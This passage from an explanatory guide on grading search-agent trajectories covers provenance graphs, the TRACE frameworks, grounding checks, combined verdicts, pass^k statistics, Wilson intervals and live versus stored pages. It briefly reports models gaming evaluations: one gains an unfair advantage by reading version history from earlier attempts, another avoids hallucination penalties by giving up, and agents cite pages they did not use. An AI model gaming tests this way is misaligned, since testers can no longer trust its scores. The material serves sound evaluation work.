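Code extracts the queries and results from the log. A language model then labels where the contents of each later query and each fact in the answer came from, producing a graph with arrows that link them to their sources. Sang and colleagues compared these graphs with 100 drawn by people, and the arrows matched with an average F1 of 0.86.

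They applied the method to five agents on 270 questions from BrowseComp, WebWalker-Hard and DeepSearchQA, for 1,350 runs in total, and looked for three process failures:

- **Fragmented support.** Some questions have to be solved in sequence, such as finding a museum's director and then the director's age. Their evidence should form a chain. Others consist of separate conditions on one answer, and the evidence for each condition should lead to the answer more directly.
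- **Dropped conditions.** Part of the question never reaches the searches that support the answer.
- **Unverified prior knowledge.** The agent uses something from memory to reach its answer without checking it.

All three were associated with wrong answers. A score combining them distinguished an agent's right runs from its wrong ones with an average AUROC between 0.84 and 0.86, depending on the benchmark and type of question. With a cutoff, the score correctly predicted whether the answer was right in 77.6% of runs. GPT-5.2 was accurate in 73.8% of runs when it read the whole trajectory and 67.7% when it saw only the list of queries.

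On BrowseComp, checking whether any query had used each condition in the question was no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.46. Checking only the main path to the answer raised the AUROC to 0.76. A keyword search of the whole log can therefore match every condition even when the agent ignored some of them in its answer.

The score measures how the evidence fits together, not whether the answer is right. Sang and colleagues examined 100 runs where the score and the correctness of the answer disagreed. In 68, the search was well organised but the answer was wrong. One agent decided early that the question was about the singer Bruno Mars, then built a coherent search around that guess despite finding facts that contradicted it. In the other 32, the agent answered correctly but its search scored poorly, sometimes just because it had repeated itself.

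The method can trace only what the agent wrote down, and the language model that draws the arrows can make mistakes. The study covered only English questions with a definite answer.

### Two frameworks called TRACE

Two research groups have each given the name TRACE to a framework for grading trajectories. Both frameworks test whether an agent's statements have support, but at different points in the run.

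#### Kim and colleagues: an evidence bank

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, presented their version at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It needs no reference trajectory. Instead, it collects the agent's tool calls and results in an evidence bank. After step *t*, the bank is

*E*ₜ = {(*a*₁, *i*₁, *o*₁), …, (*a*ₜ, *i*ₜ, *o*ₜ)},

where *a* is the tool, *i* the input and *o* the result. At each step, an LLM judge decides whether the agent's written reasoning follows from the bank as it stood before that step. If it does not, the step counts as a hallucination, even if the agent correctly recalled a fact from memory. In run D, the bank would contain only the search for "7 + 7", so a statement that entry costs €14 would fail.

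When the answer is correct, the judge also picks the smallest set of evidence needed to reach it. Efficiency is the size of that set divided by the size of the whole bank. A strict judge might give run A only 50%, because the museum's page alone is enough to establish the fee, even though the agent needed the search to find that page. A third measure, adaptivity, is how often the agent tries a sensible alternative after a tool fails.

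To test the method, Kim and colleagues took correct trajectories from GTA, a benchmark in which agents use tools on images and text, and added known faults. They compared judges that read the whole trajectory with judges that used the evidence bank. With the evidence bank, accuracy at detecting hallucinations rose from 89.7% to 95.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 89.0% to 96.0% for Llama-3.3-70B, but stayed at 94.7% for o3-mini. Faults that researchers add may be easier to spot than those agents make on their own.

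The measures can distinguish agents with nearly equal accuracy. These are the results for three agents on GTA, with the last two columns averaged over four judges:

| Agent | Accuracy | Steps without hallucination | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52.8% | 97.8% | 80.6% |
| o3-mini | 52.6% | 99.4% | 62.5% |
| Qwen-72B | 52.0% | 95.1% | 79.7% |

Mistral-7B usually gave up, so it scored 99.9% for avoiding hallucination but only 1.5% for accuracy. A model can easily satisfy a rule against unsupported statements by doing nothing, just as it can with a ban on certain tools.

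#### Chen and colleagues: one score for a research run

The other *TRACE*, by Chen, Jiang and colleagues, appeared at the ACM Web Conference in April 2026 and is for deep research agents. It gives each run a utility score,

*U* = *A* × *E*^*v* × *C*^*w*,

where *A* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *E* is efficiency, *C* is "cognitive quality", and *v* and *w* are weights. Cognitive quality is a weighted average of grounding and of how quickly the agent recovers from misleading information.

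For grounding, a language model estimates the probability *p* that the cited evidence supports each of the answer's *N* claims. The score is the geometric mean,

*G* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_*N*)^(1/*N*).

A single bad claim lowers *G*, the geometric mean of the claims' probabilities, more than it lowers an ordinary average. If nine claims have a probability of 0.95 and one has 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.86 but *G* is 0.60. The effect is much weaker in a long report. With 99 claims at 0.95 and one at 0.01, *G* is 0.91, so a tester who wants to catch every invented claim should also look at the lowest probability.

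Chen and colleagues tested agents on 500 research tasks. Four of the results were:

| Agent | Correct answers | Grounding | Efficiency | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.2% | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 75.4% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.8% | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| AgentFounder-30B | 60.1% | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

AgentFounder answered fewer questions correctly than DeepSeek but scored much higher on utility, mostly because it was more efficient. But the utility figures are hard to reconcile with the formula. Wrong answers score zero, so AgentFounder could average 0.81 over all tasks only if its correct runs averaged about 1.35. The published figures probably cover only correct runs, in which case the ranking doesn't reflect how often each agent is wrong.

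Chen and colleagues' utility score requires a known answer. Kim and colleagues' judge can detect hallucinations without one, so a tester could use it on questions from real users.

### When a supported claim is still a problem

A tool result can support a claim and still be wrong, as when an outdated museum page supports the €12 fee. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined pages cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on politics, health and the environment, and found that about 16% appeared to be AI-generated. Such pages may be accurate, but a support test would accept them even if they weren't. For important facts, a tester can require an official source or two independent ones.

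The source may also be accurate but answer a slightly different question. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) gave search agents true evidence about questions close to the one asked, and the agents sometimes took their answer from it. Telling them to check the conditions of the question reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. In the museum task, an agent might report the fee for a Harbour Museum in another city. If the judge is given only the claim "adult entry costs €14" and a page with that price, it will pass the answer, so the claim has to include the details that identify its subject, such as the city.

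Requiring support for every claim is too strict. An agent shouldn't lose points for mentioning that Paris is in France without having retrieved it, but Kim and colleagues' test would count that as a hallucination. A tester can exempt facts that are widely known and unlikely to change, but not the fact that the user asked the agent to find.

Finally, an agent can cite a page that supports its answer without having used that page. The agent in run A may have answered €14 from memory, whatever fee the page gave. To find out, a tester can repeat the run with an altered copy of the page that gives the fee as €17. If the agent still answers €14 and cites the page, it is probably answering from memory. If it answers €17, it is relying on the page. An agent that responds to the conflict by searching again is doing good research, so the tester should read the trajectory before failing it.

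## Combining the checks into one verdict

Each check on a Harbour Museum run gives its own yes or no. To count passes or compare two agents, a tester has to combine those results into one verdict per run.

### All must pass, or a weighted score

Write *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ for the results of the checks, each 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. If every check must pass, the verdict is the product

*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ,

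which is how Cao and colleagues identified corrupt successes. A weighted score instead gives each check a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and accepts a run if

*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ ≥ *T*,

where *T* is a threshold that the tester picks.

The table shows the result of applying both rules to the first version of the museum test. The weights are 0.3 for calling web_search, 0.2 for the eight-word minimum and 0.5 for the two required strings. The threshold is 0.7.

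| Run | web_search | Eight words | Strings | All must pass | Weighted score | Score of at least 0.7 | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1.0 | Pass | Yes |
| B | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | 0.7 | Pass | No |
| C | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 0.5 | Fail | No |
| D | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1.0 | Pass | No |
| E | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | 0.8 | Pass | Yes |
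| F | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1.0 | Pass | No |
| G | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | 0.7 | Pass | Yes |

If every check must pass, the test accepts A, D and F. D and F are false passes, and E and G are false fails, so four of the seven verdicts are wrong.

Every run except C passes under the weighted score. This corrects the verdicts on E and G, but it also wrongly passes B, where a correct answer makes up for the missing search. B and G have the same results on all three checks, so they get the same score under any weights, and only a better check can tell them apart.

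A tester can make one check compulsory within a weighted score by giving it enough weight. A run that fails only that check scores 1 − *w*, so the run fails overall whenever *w* is greater than 1 − *T*. Here, any weight above 0.3 would make the search compulsory.

A weighted score suits tasks where some parts are useful without the rest. Anthropic recommends partial credit for a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund, because it did better than an agent that failed immediately. A long report that covers nine of ten required facts also deserves partial credit. A weighted score doesn't suit the museum task, because the user asked the agent to look up the fee, and an agent that guesses correctly hasn't done any of that.

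When a run must pass every check, more good runs fail by mistake. If each of four checks wrongly rejects 5% of good runs, and their errors are independent, the whole test rejects 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of them.

#### Mixed rules

Some benchmarks combine a weighted score with conditions that nothing can outweigh. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, grade agents on 300 tasks with the formula

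score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness),

and a run passes at 0.75. Safety drops to zero if code finds a forbidden action, such as an email to someone the task did not authorise. One task asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" when the contact list has three people named Zhang. Nine of the 14 models scored zero on all three attempts, because writing to any of the three without asking first breaks a safety rule.

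Robustness is the share of failing tools that the agent later got to work, and it counts as 1 if no tool failed. A run without tool failures therefore gets the full 0.2 for robustness and can pass with only about 69% of the task complete.

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a softer rule for 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing products and planning trips. An LLM judge scores each part of the result from 1 to 5, and a run passes if its weighted average is at least 85% and no part scores below 3. Code and citation checks run first, and their findings go to the judge as evidence. These findings cannot fail a run by themselves, because a single one, such as a cited page that would not load, may matter little to the user.

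Recalculating the results with a few other thresholds is worthwhile because any threshold is partly arbitrary. Ye and colleagues did this and compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Thresholds of 0.70 and 0.80 gave almost the same ranking of models as 0.75 (correlations of 0.89 and 0.93), but a threshold of 0.90 changed it more (0.74).

### The corrected museum test

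Three changes correct the four wrong verdicts:

- accepting fetch_page as well as web_search corrects run G;
- lowering the unstated minimum from eight words to three corrects run E;
- requiring the tool results to support every claim in the answer corrects runs D and F.

| Run | Look-up | Three words | Strings | Grounded | Verdict | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
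| B | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | No |
| C | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | No |
| D | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | No |
| E | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| F | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | No |
| G | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |

In code, the test looks like this, where `judge` is an LLM judge that returns true if the pages support every claim:

```python
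LOOKUP = {"web_search", "fetch_page"}

def grade(run, judge):
    answer = run.final_answer
    results = {
        "looked_up": any(c.name in LOOKUP for c in run.calls),
        "length": len(answer.split()) >= 3,
        "content": "€14" in answer and "1 March 2026" in answer,
    }
    if all(results.values()):
        pages = [c.result for c in run.calls if c.name in LOOKUP]
        results["grounded"] = judge(run.question, answer, pages)
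    else:
        results["grounded"] = None    # the judge did not run
    return all(results.values()), results
```

The cheap checks run first, and the judge runs only if they all pass. Runs B and C fail these checks, so the judge reads only five of the seven runs. While developing a test, it is worth paying for the judge on every run, because skipping it hides any disagreement between the judge and the other checks.

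The function returns each check's result along with the verdict, as the one in *Your First Agent Evaluation* does. Two agents can both pass 60% of their runs and need different repairs. If most of one agent's failures are in "looked_up", the developer should look at its prompt and tool list. If the other mostly fails "grounded", it is searching but not using what it finds.

The groundedness check alone gives the correct verdict on these seven runs, but the string check is needed to catch a wrong price copied from an outdated page. The look-up check mainly saves money, since the judge would fail an answer with no tool results behind it anyway. The length check never changes the verdict, because any answer with both strings has at least three words. Its only use is to show the developer that an answer was empty or cut off.

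Seven correct verdicts are weak evidence that the test works, because the tester made each change in response to one of these runs. A new run could easily expose another fault. For example, the test still rejects "14 euros, since 1 March 2026". The tester needs to collect fresh runs and write down the right verdicts before the test grades them. If the tester then changes the test to fix its mistakes on those runs, measuring its error rate requires another fresh set.

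### Repeated runs

An agent that passes once may fail the next time. If it passes a task with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, then

- the chance that at least one of *k* runs passes, called pass@*k*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*;
- the chance that all *k* runs pass, called pass^*k*, is *p*^*k*.

For an agent that passes 75% of the time, the two measures quickly move apart:

| Number of runs | At least one passes | All pass |
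|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 98% | 42% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 24% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 6% |

The first measure suits tasks where a check can pick out the successful attempt, such as writing code that has automatic tests. It is less useful for a search agent, because someone who asks three times for the museum's fee and gets two different answers cannot tell which is right. For a search agent, the chance that all runs pass matters more.

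These formulas apply to one task at a time, and applying them to an average over many tasks can give very wrong results. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 coding-agent configurations ten times each on 500 programming tasks. One agent passed 34.4% of its runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, at least one of five runs would have passed on 88% of tasks, and all five would have passed on 0.5%. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

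The tester should therefore estimate each measure per task and then average. If *c* of *m* runs of a task passed, the estimate of pass^*k* is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With four passes in five runs, pass^3 is 4/10, or 40%. Cubing the observed pass rate of 80% gives 51%, and this shortcut is too high on average.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses a similar shortcut on 507 business tasks with 20 runs each. GPT-5.2 passed all 20 runs on only 44 tasks, or 8.7%, but its published pass^20 is 11.75%. The differences between models are much larger than this gap. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but its pass^20 was 17.60%, compared with 47.53% for Claude Opus 5.

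Repetition also shows how much a score can vary by chance. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the best and worst of ten identical runs of the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero did not remove the variation. An improvement of two or three points in a single run may therefore be noise.

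Repeated runs are independent only if each starts from a clean state. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history from earlier attempts. A search agent could benefit in the same way from pages or notes saved during earlier runs.

### How much a small test can show

Suppose an agent passes 18 of 20 independent runs. Its true pass rate could be well below 90%, and a confidence interval shows by how much. The Wilson interval is

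(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p̂* is the observed pass rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. Over many tests, intervals from this formula contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For 18 passes in 20 runs, it gives about 70% to 97%. One line of Python does the calculation:

```python
binomtest(18, 20).proportion_ci(method="wilson")    # from scipy.stats
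```

The more familiar formula, *p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), gives 77% to 103%, but a pass rate can't exceed 100%. For 20 passes in 20 runs, it gives exactly 100% with no uncertainty, while Wilson gives 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults on a real tool-use test with 20 questions. In their simulations, the familiar formula usually understated the uncertainty in small tests. They recommend Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones.

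At the same pass rate, a larger test of 200 runs narrows the range to between 85% and 93%. The formula also applies to the verdicts of the museum test. Even if all seven runs had been fresh and randomly chosen, seven correct verdicts would be compatible with an accuracy as low as 65%.

Anthropic suggests starting an evaluation with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, because early changes to an agent often have effects large enough to see in a small sample.

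#### More tasks or more runs

Twenty runs of the museum task are not the same as one run each of 20 tasks. The first shows how reliably the agent finds this museum's fee, and the second says more about how well it looks things up in general. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. For *M* randomly chosen tasks with *N* runs each, the variance of the average pass rate is

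(*τ*² + *v*/*N*) / *M*,

where *τ*² is the variance of the true pass rates between tasks, and *v* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only the second term.

Suppose the average pass rate is 75% and the tasks' rates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, so *τ*² is 0.09 and *v* is 0.0975. A tester who can do 100 runs could use 20 tasks five times each, which gives a standard error of 7.4 percentage points, or 100 tasks once each, which gives 4.3. The second plan is better for estimating the average, although it cannot show how reliable the agent is on any one task. Milletarì and Kundu note that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks, so neither plan helps if the tasks are unlike the questions real users ask.

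### Comparing the checks with human judgement

A tester can check how reliable a test is by labeling a sample of runs by hand, without seeing the automatic results, and then comparing the labels with those results. Suppose 80 of 100 runs should pass, and the test wrongly rejects four of them and wrongly accepts six of the other 20. Its results match the hand labels on 90% of runs, and its overall pass rate of 82% is close to the true 80%. Neither figure shows that the test accepts 30% of the runs that should fail.

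The tester should count false passes and false fails separately for each check. Each check needs its own label, such as whether the agent looked up the fee or whether the page supports the answer, because a single label for the whole run cannot show which check was wrong.

If the agent is good, a random sample may contain too few failing runs to test the checks. One remedy is to plant faults in good runs and see whether the checks catch them. Huang and colleagues planted four kinds of fault, such as a changed price or a slightly altered name, and their grader caught 90.7% of the planted faults.

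Human labels also show how much agreement is possible. Huang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other when scoring parts of a result (0.63 versus 0.64), but less well when deciding whether a web page supported a claim (0.71 versus 0.81). The web page check therefore needs more human review.

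Reading every trajectory takes too long, but the ones where checks disagree are a good place to start. In the museum example, those include D and F, which pass the string check but fail the groundedness check.

Ye and colleagues compared their grader, which mixes code and an LLM judge, with an LLM judge alone. The lone judge had the full transcript and the grader's source code, but it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the mixed grader found and 15 of 118 failures to recover from tool errors. Two people reviewed the missed cases without knowing which grader had flagged them, and they agreed with the mixed grader on all 12 safety cases and 13 of the 15 others. When the lone judge was also given the server logs, it still missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms.

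The reviewers also read 100 cases where the two graders agreed, and overturned the graders' verdict in five. Checks can agree and all be wrong, so a tester should also read some of the cases where they agree.

### Live pages and stored pages

Search agents add another source of noise, because the web changes between tests. Huang and colleagues measured this by grading the same saved runs three times against the live versions of the cited pages. The average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30 days. When they reran three agents after 30 days and graded the new answers promptly, scores did not generally decline and the agents kept their ranking. Live tests can therefore compare agents fairly if the tester runs and grades them all at about the same time.

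The museum test avoids part of this problem because its judge reads the page text saved in the log. Liu and colleagues published page excerpts with their results for a similar reason. Grading against the live page instead checks whether the answer is still right today.

A tester can also use stored pages during the run itself, as BrowseComp-Plus does. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, gave the same models the same tasks under both conditions:

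| Benchmark | Model | Live web | Stored pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| BFCL Web Search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| MultiAgentBench Research | Llama 3.1-70B | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| MultiAgentBench Research | GPT-4o-mini | 30.6% | 68.3% |

The trajectories suggested three reasons for the gap. Some live pages no longer existed, some sites returned empty or garbled text to automated visitors, and some results contained so much advertising that they used up the model's token budget. *TimeWarp* predicts that sites' defences against automated visitors will become stricter, which would make live tests even harder.

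The gap reflects more than the web's unreliability. The researchers built the stored collection from the benchmarks' official sources and checked it by hand, so agents searching it also had cleaner text and less irrelevant material. Zhu and colleagues warn against treating the gap as a causal estimate.

Stored pages can also make a system look better than it is on today's web. *LiveWeb-IE* (2026) tested programs that extract facts from web pages, using copies from the early 2010s and the live versions from November 2025. It included only pages where the fact was still present and unchanged. With GPT-4o, accuracy (F1) on the live pages was on average about 15% lower for the standard methods and 8% lower for the paper's own.

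For most teams, stored pages are better for comparing versions of an agent during development, and a smaller live test can then show whether the gains hold on the real web. Testers can also simulate some of the web's unreliability in a stored test. Ye and colleagues made tool calls fail or stall at random, at rates of up to 60%. The share of tasks that agents passed at least once in three attempts hardly changed, but the share they passed all three times fell by up to 24 percentage points.
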